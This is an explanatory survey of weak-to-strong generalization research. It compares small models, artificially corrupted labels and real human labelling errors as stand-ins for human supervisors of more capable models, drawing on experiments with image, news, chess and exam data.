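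When a supervisor is less confident on difficult items, developers can discard its least confident labels. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the small model's most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but not when they were about 70% to 80% accurate. The small models' confidence was usually a good guide to their accuracy. People who have been persuaded by a wrong argument may be very confident, so discarding uncertain labels would remove fewer of their errors.

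### Models taught to make mistakes

Flipping labels on long prompts produces errors that hardly anyone would make. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used more plausible errors. They finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They did this for eight pretrained models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 finetuned models.

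Bob follows a different error rule in each task. He says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it is in the Eastern Hemisphere. He thinks the largest city in a region is its capital, and that a review is positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. When checking addition, he accepts totals whose first digit is one too high. He also takes words such as "not" and "never" as signs that one sentence contradicts another.

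Some of these errors were hard for the models to learn. To measure this, Mallen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' final-layer activations, some to predict Bob's answers and others to predict Alice's. They then scored both sets against the truth on hard questions using *AUROC*, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The averages were 0.53 for Bob's classifiers and 0.87 for Alice's, so overall the models had learned to answer quite differently in the two cases.

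On capitals, though, Bob scored 0.89 and Alice 0.93, so the models had apparently learned little of Bob's mistake. Mallen and colleagues compared this with weak-to-strong generalization, since finetuning on wrong answers had largely left the right ones in place. This may be partly because the largest city in a region often is its capital, which would make many of Bob's answers correct. Still, the result is a warning that an error can be easy to describe and natural for a person to make without being easy for a model to learn.

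Models that learned to make Bob's mistakes still represented the truth internally. Mallen and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' activations for easy questions with Alice's name, then applied them to hard questions with Bob's name. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's and Alice's scores. The classifiers worked best on activations from the middle layers. Those trained on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead of the truth.

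This result is encouraging because it suggests that a student can imitate errors without losing its knowledge of the correct answers. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which models finetuned on biased labels gave very biased answers but still had strong internal representations of the correct concept. But Mallen and colleagues trained each model on Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's errors, so training rewarded keeping track of the truth, and the name indicated when to answer truthfully. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment is trained only on the supervisor's labels. Removing Alice's examples would show how much of the model's knowledge remains when training never rewards truthful answers separately.

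Labels were important for extracting the truth from these models' activations. *Contrast-consistent search*, a method that learns without labels, looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident answers. It recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it to Alice's easy questions, using labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "true". It recovered only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions.

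### Features more salient than the truth

Methods that search for the truth without labels can find something else that the model represents more strongly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using several prompting methods and linear classifiers. Some learned without labels, and others learned from correct labels on a much easier task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger.

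Canavan and colleagues had each method choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. They added a feature unrelated to correctness to one of the two solutions, picked at random. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by no more than 5 points, and rewriting a solution in the past or future tense by no more than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement had the largest effect because it is the most salient of the three features to the model.

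A similar pattern appeared with political statements that had separate labels for factual correctness and political stance. When the question was about stance, the answers from all the methods matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. But when the question was about factual correctness, the answers from nearly all the methods still matched the stance labels better. On comments from news sites, the answers from most methods matched toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the question was about sexual explicitness.

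Political stance is a plausible source of human error, because raters may be too ready to accept claims that favour their own side. A student trained on their labels could follow stance because it is already salient and the labels partly reward it. But many of the labels would still be correct, which would push the student towards the truth. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that had no labels for the test task, so their experiment can't show which influence would be stronger. They acknowledge that they didn't test finetuning or weak-to-strong methods.

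They also note that weak-to-strong methods often use confidence losses similar to those in some of the methods they tested. A student can be just as confident about a statement's political stance as about its truth, so rewarding confidence could strengthen the wrong feature.

### Inheriting a supervisor's shortcuts

A supervisor may rely on a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Cows often appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model trained on ordinary photographs may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked when a strong student inherits this type of mistake.

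They found that much depends on how often unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, appear in the training data. Their theory uses three proportions: the share of unusual cases in the supervisor's training data, in the student's training data and in the test. Suppose the student represents backgrounds in a completely different way from its supervisor and has plenty of weak labels. Up to the same constant, the extra errors due to backgrounds are then:

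supervisor: (test share − supervisor's share)²

student: (student's share − supervisor's share)²

For example, suppose 10% of the supervisor's training images and half of the test images are unusual. The supervisor's extra error is 0.4² = 0.16. If 10% of the student's own training images are unusual, the student has no extra error. At 30% its extra error is 0.04, and at 50% it is 0.16, the same as the supervisor's. Surprisingly, giving the student a balanced set of images removes its advantage over the supervisor in handling backgrounds.

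A fitted model tends to be most reliable near the average of the data it learned from. In this simplified case, the student can't use the supervisor's background features, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the student's training images. That average is reliable if those images have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's training images, and becomes less reliable as the two mixes diverge. The student can still benefit from filtering out other noise in the supervisor's labels, but if the mixes differ enough, it can end up worse than the supervisor overall.

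Liu and colleagues then tested pretrained image models on four datasets, training only the final classifier. One dataset contained birds against typical or unusual backgrounds, and another faces in which age and gender were correlated. When the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students trained on similarly unbalanced images improved on it, on average across model pairs, in all four datasets. The improvement shrank as the students' images became more balanced.

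These results are about accuracy, so they don't show directly which errors the students copied. The share of wrong labels also wasn't held constant, as it was in the equal-error experiments. A supervisor that relies on backgrounds makes more mistakes on unusual images, so a balanced set of images will usually contain more wrong labels. Some of the students' difficulty may therefore come from having worse labels.

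Liu and colleagues also proposed a remedy. After ordinary training, they retrained each student on the images it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less than cross-entropy does. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on their language models without success.

The choice of images may explain the difference. With an unbalanced supervisor and balanced student data, training on all the images instead of the confident ones reduced accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy reduced it by only 0.5 to 1 point. The confident set tended to leave out unusual images, which a supervisor that relies on backgrounds is most likely to mislabel. But the method depends on the student being less confident about those images. A student that has already learned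 a very salient human error might be most confident about the mislabeled images.

### How artificial errors differ from human ones

The experiments with artificial errors give good evidence that a strong model's ability to imitate its supervisor easily can cause poor generalization. They also suggest how large the effect could be, from almost no recovery when the supervisor's answer is in the prompt to substantial gains when errors are random. Human supervision probably lies between these extremes, but the range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast.

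A researcher could get very different PGRs from equally accurate labels by choosing where to put the errors. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that errors that students generalize well from, such as random noise, are trivial to find. To make the choice less arbitrary, researchers would need to know where people make errors.

Artificial rules are also much more consistent than people usually are. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels on the longest prompts, every label in that group was wrong. People might be wrong on only 40% of long prompts, and a student that followed the majority label wouldn't copy those errors. An easy extension would keep 300 wrong labels among 1,000 items but spread them over the longest 300, 400, 500 or 700 prompts. The share of wrong labels among those prompts would fall from 100% to 75%, 60% and 43%. This would show whether students stop copying the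 errors around when most labels become correct, or keep copying them because length is so salient.

People also have many weaknesses at once. If 300 wrong labels come from ten misconceptions, a student gets about 30 examples of each, instead of 300 of one rule. That should make each error slower to learn. However, if pretraining covered these misconceptions, the student may need very few examples. Pretraining probably gives it no reason to expect a supervisor who is always wrong about long prompts. Experiments with one artificial rule could therefore overstate or understate how quickly students would learn human errors.

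Researchers could make artificial labels more realistic by taking items that many people have labelled, estimating how often people get each one wrong, and generating new labels with those error rates. They could then add or remove random slips while keeping the errors people share, or move the shared errors to other items while keeping the overall error rate the same. Training students on each version would show how much of the damage comes from the particular items people find difficult.

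## Experiments with real human labels

The most direct way to test whether small models are good stand-ins for human supervisors is to have people supply the flawed labels. Burns and colleagues proposed having third graders (about eight or nine years old) supervise the strongest available models, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

One reason may be convenience. Burns and colleagues counted the lack of human participants as an advantage of their set-up, because it makes experiments quick to repeat. Later work has often kept using weak models in place of humans. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, uses a weak model that "simulates human supervision". *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) proposes ways to give unreliable labels less weight, but leaves it to further research to adapt these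 methods to human annotators, whose biases and expertise vary.

A good version of the test would compare the children's labels with those of an equally accurate small model and with a third set containing the same number of random errors. The third set matters because children guess when they don't know an answer. If most of their errors were guesses, the result would look reassuring without testing what happens when children share a misconception. Asking several children each question would help separate guesses from misconceptions.

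### Guessing a blogger's gender

The closest published experiment is a side comparison in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a study by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) of how to do without human labels. They had a language model label its own training data, choosing labels that it could easily predict from one another and that did not contradict each other. They wanted a task on which the model was clearly better than people, so they gave it pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had it pick the man's. The correct answers came from the genders the bloggers had reported.

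Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, labelled 100 test pairs with 60% accuracy. They also labelled 48 pairs, with 53.8% accuracy, for use as examples in Llama 3.1 70B's prompt. The model reached about 80% accuracy when the examples in its prompt were correctly labelled, and scored lower when they had the annotators' labels.

Poor human labels therefore kept a model from using all of its ability. We would expect this if the model had copied the annotators' errors, but also if the labels contained almost no information. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 48 pairs would get between 21 and 27 right about two thirds of the time, and 53.8% of 48 is about 26.

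Random labels can do similar damage. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the gender task with random labels in the prompt, and the model did significantly worse than with no examples. But random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points when the model judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and by about 13 points when it judged claims about common misconceptions. Presumably the examples still showed the model what kind of answer to give.

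Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the model was right about 75% of the time with no examples, while the original study reported about 65%. They suspect that the prompt format explains part of the difference. With correct labels, they measured about 78%. Good labels therefore added only about 3 points in their tests, which makes it hard to compare one set of labels with another.

Prompting is also a weak test of imitation, because it doesn't change the model's weights and 48 examples are too few to establish most patterns of error. On other tasks, Wen and colleagues compared labels their model had generated with randomly flipped labels of equal accuracy, and the random errors consistently did more harm. Burns and colleagues, however, found that random errors were among the least harmful when they finetuned students on many labels. A prompt may contain too few labels for random errors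 to average out, while the model's own mistakes may do little harm because it would have made them anyway.

The annotators' answers to the 100 test pairs could still help test for imitation. If the model repeated the annotators' errors more often with their labels in its prompt than with random labels of equal accuracy, that would suggest imitation. But with only about 40 wrong answers to compare, a modest difference could easily be due to chance.

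### Wrong labels on photographs

Researchers who study noisy labels have much larger collections of human mistakes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel two standard sets of 50,000 tiny photographs each. Three workers labelled each image in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as truck, cat and ship, and one worker labelled each image in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

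On CIFAR-10, 17.7% of individual labels were wrong. A majority vote of the three workers, with ties broken at random, was wrong about half as often, on 9.0% of images. If each worker had independently had a 17.7% chance of error on every image, the vote would have been wrong on at most 8.3% of images, so the workers must have tended to fail on the same images.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues simulated errors that matched how often people confused one class with another, changing only which images were mislabelled. If workers called a quarter of the trucks cars, the simulation relabelled a random quarter of the trucks as cars. The table shows the accuracy of a standard image classifier trained on each set of labels. The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one.

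| Labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | 0% | 92.9% | |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, correct | 0% | 76.7% | |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

These figures give a rough PGR if we treat the workers as the weak supervisor and assume they would be as accurate on the test images as on the training images. Across the three sets with one worker per image, PGR was about 0.2 to 0.4 with human errors and about 0.8 with simulated errors. The classifier trained on the majority vote was less accurate than the vote itself, so its PGR was negative.

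Human errors probably did more damage because they depend on the image. Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters based on how a network trained on correct labels represented the images. Workers' mistakes differed clearly between clusters, while the simulated mistakes hardly differed. A student that represents the same clusters can use them to predict some of the workers' mistakes.

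Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorised wrong labels from people more easily than simulated wrong labels. They counted an image as memorised once the network gave one label a probability above 95%. They attribute the difference to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images.

The harm was largely avoidable on CIFAR-10. DivideMix, a method that selects the labels that look correct and uses the remaining images separately, reached 92.6% accuracy on the "worst" set, compared with 77.7% for standard training. DivideMix also trains two networks and uses stronger data augmentation, so not all of the gain comes from handling errors better. Its accuracy was almost the same with human and simulated errors, and a related method did slightly better with the human ones.

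On CIFAR-100, human errors were only 1.2 points more harmful than simulated errors under standard training, and several of the special methods did slightly better with human errors. With a hundred classes, the pairs of classes that people confuse may account for much of the pattern in their mistakes. Some of these mistakes are also defensible. Several photographs labeled "flatfish" show a man holding one, and workers tended to answer "man".

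### Wrong labels in news articles

The photographs allow a comparison of people with simulated noise, but not with other models. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) provides six sets of flawed labels for the same 5,885 sentences from news articles, including one set from GPT-3.5. The task is to find every name in a sentence and say whether it belongs to a person, a place, an organisation or something else.

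They finetuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each set and scored it by F1. F1 falls when the model misses a name, marks something that isn't a name, or gives a name the wrong type. The noise level is 100 minus the F1 of the labels themselves. As with the photographs, the simulated errors kept the real confusions between types but placed them on random words.

| Source of the labels | Noise level | F1 with real errors | F1 with simulated errors |
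|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels | 0% | 94.0 | |
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Online workers, counting a label as correct if any worker gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Online workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Automatic matching with databases of names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Combined rules, name lists and older models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

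Real errors did more harm than simulated ones in five of the six sets, by 2 to 6 points. In the sixth, the combined rules, they did less. The comparison probably understates the extra harm from real errors, because matching the simulated sets to the real ones word by word left the simulated sets with somewhat more wrong names.

Treating each set of labels as a weak supervisor again gives a rough PGR of 0.23 for the online workers' majority vote and 0.21 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.39 and 0.38 for the simulated versions of their errors. This is one of the few places where we can compare a human and a language model as supervisors of the same student on the same items. The student did about equally well with both, even though the workers mostly overlooked names and GPT-3.5 often marked words that were not names.

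The comparison is limited because the two supervisors had different noise levels, the labels and the student were scored on different sentences, and GPT-3.5 is much larger than XLM-RoBERTa, so it was not a weak model supervising a strong one. Still, the result doesn't suggest that human errors are much easier to copy than a language model's. The largest difference between real and simulated errors, 6 points, was for GPT-3.5's labels.

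Merdjanovska and colleagues also measured when the student learned the errors. They trained it for 100 epochs and, after each one, compared its answers on the training sentences with both the flawed and the correct labels. With simulated errors, the student matched the correct labels better in the early epochs and learned the errors only later. With real errors, it matched the flawed labels better from the start. A smaller model and a randomly initialised one showed the same pattern.

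As a result, early stopping hardly helped. Using the correct test labels to choose the best epoch raised F1 by only 0.6 points on average. Early stopping had helped considerably on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, where a small model supplied the labels. The two results use different measures, but if large models also learn human errors from the start of training, no stopping point will avoid them.

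Removing the errors helped much more. When the labels came from the workers' majority vote, training only on sentences whose labels were entirely correct raised F1 from 70.5 to 86.0. That requires knowing which labels are wrong, and the best of the six existing methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues tried reached only 74.1 on the same labels.

The student's answers on new sentences also suggest that it copied errors. It did badly on names that human labellers had mislabelled in training, whereas with low levels of simulated error it did nearly as well on mislabelled names as on correctly labelled ones. Part of this difference may be because people mislabel the names that are hardest to classify, which even a student trained on correct labels might struggle with.

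### How far these results apply to stronger students

The students in these experiments are not far more capable than the people who labelled their data. XLM-RoBERTa can find names more accurately than the online workers, but it learns to do so from correct labels, whereas a strong student in the weak-to-strong set-up often already represents the right answers.

This difference could make a stronger model either less or more likely to imitate human errors. A student that already has good answers of its own may copy fewer errors than XLM-RoBERTa did. But a model trained on a vast amount of human text may also recognise people's mistakes sooner than an image classifier could, and so learn to imitate them. The rough PGRs above therefore don't reliably predict the results for stronger models.

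The comparison between kinds of error is more likely to carry over, because it holds the student fixed. It is consistent with the experiments on artificial error patterns, in which labels of equal accuracy produced very different students. In the experiments on photographs and news articles, the errors people actually made tended to be more harmful than random errors with the same overall rates of confusion between classes. This supports the idea that human errors are easier to learn than random noise, but it doesn't show that they are easier to learn than a small model's errors, which also depend on the item.

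### Learning from weak chess players

Human errors can also cancel out. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained chess models to predict the moves in games between fairly weak players, and some of the models played better than any of the players they had learned from. Like Maia, these models learned only to imitate. The improvement came from nearly always playing the move they predicted was most probable, instead of sampling from all the moves a person might make.

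Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest divide equally between three different blunders. A model that plays each move as often as these players do will find the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays their most common move instead, it will find the best move every time, because only 20% of players make each blunder.

The same rule makes the model's play worse when players share a mistake. If 60% of them make the same mistake in a position, a model that always plays the most common move will make it every time. A model can therefore surpass the players it imitates only when their mistakes are varied enough. In the chess experiments, a model trained on games from a somewhat stronger pool of players did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues linked this to less variety in the data.

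A chess model that improves in this way combines what its teachers collectively knew, as the majority vote on the photographs did, without using any knowledge they all lacked. Someone supervising a superhuman model wants more than this, because the most common human answer to the hardest questions may be wrong. A student could outperform each of its human supervisors and still share every mistake that most of them make.

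### When human preference is the answer key

The reward-modelling task of Burns and colleagues, one of the original weak-to-strong tasks, already uses human judgments, but as the ground truth. Its strong ceiling is therefore a large model trained on people's choices between responses, which makes it the best available model of the raters.

This changes what PGR measures. Suppose the raters choose the worse response in 25% of pairs, the small model agrees with them on 65% of pairs, and the ceiling model agrees on 80%. A judge who always picked the better response would agree with the raters on only 75% of pairs and have a PGR of 0.67. A student that had learned to predict the raters' choices, including their mistakes, as well as the ceiling model does would have a PGR of 1.

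The low scores on this task, usually around 0.1, show that the students recovered little of the ceiling model's ability to predict raters. They don't measure how well the students judged the responses. Some of the raters' habits may never have reached the students. If raters reward a subtlety of tone that the small model can't detect, its labels won't reflect that habit, but the ceiling model can learn it directly from human choices. Burns and colleagues left open why students did so much worse on this task than on the language benchmarks.

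PGR rose to between 0.3 and 0.4 when Burns and colleagues combined finetuning on the text of the conversations with early stopping based on ground truth. This suggests that students could predict raters considerably better than their results with naive finetuning indicated.

A similar problem affects an experiment by Wen and colleagues on Alpaca, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Each training pair had a label from one person, while the correct answer for each test pair was the majority vote of four people. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the vote on 65.5% of test pairs after finetuning on the human labels, and on 68.0% after finetuning on labels it generated itself.

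The model may have done better with its own labels because they didn't contain one person's slips and peculiar tastes. But a mistake that most of the four voters made would count as the correct answer, so the test can't show whether the student copied errors that people share. The labels also may not have mattered much. When Shrivastava and colleagues put a single example with a random label in the prompt, accuracy was within a point of the accuracy with several correctly labelled examples.

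### Finding tasks with a known answer

To measure whether a student model copies people's errors, researchers need correct answers that do not come from the people who made the errors. The task must also be one those people cannot do reliably, so that it resembles supervising a superhuman model. Meeting both conditions is hard because researchers usually check whether a label is correct by asking someone.

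The noisy-label experiments have good answer keys because careful people can do the tasks. For instance, the correct labels in *NoiseBench* came from a semi-automatic revision that changed 7% of the experts' original annotations. Preference data, by contrast, covers judgments that people may get wrong, and it contains no separate record of which response was better.

Guessing a blogger's gender meets both conditions, because the correct answers come from the bloggers and the annotators were barely better than chance. The main weakness of this experiment was that it had too few labels, and a larger version with finetuning would be easy to design. Chess also meets both conditions, since an engine can check moves that the players misjudged.

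Another option is to choose supervisors who know less than the people who write the answer key. Burns and colleagues note that their set-up resembles *sandwiching*, a proposal in which less skilled people supervise a model and more skilled people judge the result. The third-grader test would work the same way, with adults writing the answer key, but it could not detect mistakes the adults share with the children.

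Children's mistakes may also be unusually easy for a student model to avoid copying, because adults have corrected most of them in print. People's mistakes in judging work that nobody fully understands will not have been corrected this way.

In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one participant argued that the most important cases are those in which an AI knows very well what people want to hear but believes something different. Experimenters could look for such cases in the third-grader test by asking the student, before training, for both the correct answer to each question and the answer a third grader would give. If the student gets both right and the two answers differ, it could either imitate the child or tell the truth on that question.

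## How well each stand-in resembles human error

A *stand-in* is a source of flawed labels used in place of the people who will supervise future models. Researchers have used small models, artificially corrupted labels, and people working on tasks that other people can check. Each is informative about human supervision only if its errors affect the student model the way future supervisors' errors would.

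### What a stand-in has to match

Four properties of the supervisor's errors matter:

- how many labels are wrong
- which items have the wrong labels
- how easily the student can predict the errors
- how all of this changes as the task gets harder

The error rate is the easiest feature of human error to match, but matching it is not enough. Burns and colleagues' corrupted label sets had equal error rates but produced very different students, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how well its student will do.

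A stand-in that errs on the same items as people may still be misleading if the match holds only on easy tasks. Suppose a small model and a group of people mislabel the same 30% of short programs. On long programs, the small model can't follow the code and guesses, so about half its labels are right. People rely on persuasive comments written by a capable model and are right only 20% of the time. The small model's labels on long programs would teach a student model almost nothing, while the people's labels would teach it to prefer persuasive comments to working code. This difference wouldn't show up in an experiment on short programs.

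Because predictability also depends on the student, a stand-in that was realistic for the GPT-4 students of 2023 may be unrealistic for newer models.

### Error consistency

Two accurate labellers agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether they err on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency*, which corrects for this. It records only whether each labeller was right or wrong on each item. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of items:

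chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard statistic for agreement between raters. It corrects for chance in the same way as Goel and colleagues' similarity score between models. A value of 0 means the two labellers' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same items.

Suppose a person and two models each answer 100 questions, and all three get 70 right. By chance, any two of them would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions.

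| | Questions both it and the person get wrong | Questions both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 49 | 58% | 0 |
| Model B | 21 | 61 | 82% | 0.57 |

For Model B, κ is (0.82 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.57. An experimenter who only looked for a model as accurate as the person could pick either one. Model A's errors are unrelated to the person's, while Model B repeats 21 of the person's 30 mistakes.

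Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If a third model gets 90 questions right and all ten of its errors are ones the person also makes, observed agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 66%, so κ is only 0.41. A low score between a person and a much more accurate model may therefore mean only that the model makes few errors, not that its errors are unlike human ones.

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen image classifiers on distorted pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings. People's errors overlapped with one another's well beyond chance, and the classifiers' errors overlapped even more. But on two of the three kinds of picture, the overlap between people and classifiers was close to zero, so any of these classifiers would have been a poor stand-in for a person.

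Error consistency covers only one of the four properties. It doesn't measure whether a student could predict the errors, and it counts two labellers as agreeing when they give different wrong answers. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that two systems can make the same errors by different means. A stand-in doesn't have to reason as people do, but if it makes the same errors for different reasons, the overlap may disappear on new kinds of items.

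### Do language models err where people err?

Language models learn from human writing, so they have more opportunity than image classifiers to pick up human errors. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether they do, using logic problems, in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. They tend to accept an invalid argument which concludes that some students write essays, but are much less likely to accept one of the same form which concludes that some students are professors.

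The language models had the same bias. In the Wason selection task, participants choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most of the models, like people, did better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary. On two of the three tasks, the models tended to fail on the same individual items as people, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem. The models were older ones such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

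More recent models show a similar pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. In one, coffee is on the table, somebody turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% did.

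On items like the stew question, almost every human label would be wrong, so a student model would probably learn the mistake unless it already favoured the correct answer.

Inattention doesn't explain most of these errors. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the questions that a second group of participants had got wrong, the participants tended to make the same mistakes again and even wrote justifications for them, which supports the claim that human errors depend on the item.

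Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, matched people best. Its scores across 22 combinations of topic and question format correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. In a follow-up where the scenarios differed only in incidental details, such as whether they involved coffee or stew, the correlation was 0.40. The model is therefore much better at reproducing which kinds of question people find hard than which individual questions they get wrong. A weak-to-strong experiment also needs a match on individual questions, because the student learns from individual labels.

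The similarity between the model's answers and people's seems to come from how the model processes incidental details. Disabling the attention heads (components that move information between words) that responded most to these details made the model's answers less like people's. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had a smaller effect.

The overlap is weaker on some practical tasks. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and Gemini 3 Pro used the same search engine to answer questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents. Both were right about 82% of the time, but their error consistency was only 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. On 107 questions, only one of the two was right, people on 54 and the model on 53.

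People and Gemini also differed on harder questions, despite equal overall accuracy. When a question required several pages of one document, people were right 80% of the time and Gemini 67%. When it required several documents, they did about equally well. People mostly erred by misunderstanding a page they had found, which the researchers attribute partly to tiredness, while Gemini failed equally often at finding the right page and at understanding it. When people were given the right pages, their accuracy rose to 99%. People's errors therefore depended heavily on working conditions, and a stand-in that matched them in one set-up might not match them in another.

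School and professional exams give a similar result. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students, ranked questions by how often the models got them wrong, and compared this ranking with how hard the questions were for real test-takers. The rank correlation was 0.13 on a medical licensing exam and between 0.30 and 0.39 on an English reading test and the two halves of the SAT, a US college admission test.

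Some of this weakness arises because the models were so good that they made few errors to compare with people's. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models could answer 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people. Few questions were easy for people but too hard for most of the models, at most 1.3% in any test.

### Which wrong answers do models choose?

A model may fail on the same question as a person but choose a different wrong answer. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) examined this using 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, with records of how often students had chosen each option. Students were right 60.5% of the time on average. A model that picked among the three wrong options at random would choose the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time.

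The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. The accuracies and the last column are calculated from the researchers' counts of wrong answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | When wrong, chose students' most common wrong answer | Share of all questions on which it gave that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 44% | 51.6% | 29% |
| 1.5 billion | 59% | 54.2% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 56.5% | 14% |
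| 72 billion | 86% | 59.3% | 8% |

At every size, the models chose the students' most common wrong answer well above the rate expected by chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was almost exactly as accurate as the average student, which makes it a natural candidate for a stand-in, but nearly half of its wrong answers differed from the students' most common one.

These figures depend on how the researchers presented the questions. For the results in the table, each model saw all four options and chose a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead scored the text of each option separately, the Qwen models picked the popular wrong answer only 39% to 43% of the time. Seeing plausible alternatives side by side may help mislead both students and models.

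### Are small or large models closer to people?

How well a model resembles students depends on whether one compares which wrong answers they choose or how often they are wrong. When larger models were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer slightly more often than smaller models did, but they were wrong far less often. They were also wrong on a different and presumably harder set of questions, so the closer match doesn't show that size itself makes a model's errors more human.

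In the study of everyday reasoning, people averaged 71% accuracy, and the model that most resembled them, which has 12 billion parameters, averaged 61%. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and 90% and resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. The best stand-in is therefore probably about as accurate as the people it replaces, and may be neither the smallest nor the largest model available. Experimenters who pick the weakest model that beats chance may get a supervisor that makes many errors no person would make.

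These results slightly weaken the case against small models. Some of the errors in published weak-to-strong experiments are probably ones that people would also have made, so the students may have been trained on some human-like mistakes. But the comparisons looked at people answering questions themselves, and none measured how people and small models err when they judge work by a more capable system.

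### Asking a language model to act as a person

If ordinary small models are only partly human-like, an experimenter could instead prompt a language model to imitate human raters. Simulated raters would be cheap and fast, and they could label tasks for which the experimenter already has ground truth.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early example, simulates people's choices between an assistant's responses by asking large language models to choose. It adds random noise to those choices because real raters are inconsistent. Training methods ranked similarly under simulated and human feedback. The simulation also reproduced *over-optimisation*, in which an assistant keeps scoring higher on a model of its raters' preferences while its responses stop improving or get worse.

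A simulation can be good enough to rank training methods and still have the wrong error structure for testing imitation. Random noise can reproduce how inconsistent people are, but a student can average out the noise, as Burns and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers showed. The remaining errors are those of the language model that made the choices.

Education researchers have tested simulated people more thoroughly, because they want to estimate how hard new exam questions are without recruiting students. One problem is that capable models struggle to imitate weak students. When Li and colleagues told models to act as weak students, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%. The instructions were brief and included no examples of real students' mistakes, so better prompts or finetuning might help.

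*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulated classrooms of students at different skill levels and compared their results with those from a US national mathematics assessment. Models that were weaker at mathematics often simulated struggling students better, since a model that can't solve a problem makes errors without having to imitate them.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), language models can largely reproduce how people rank questions by difficulty, though how well they do so varies widely between tests. But they underestimate how hard the questions are, and their answers vary less than people's do. On easy questions, nearly every simulated examinee may answer correctly.

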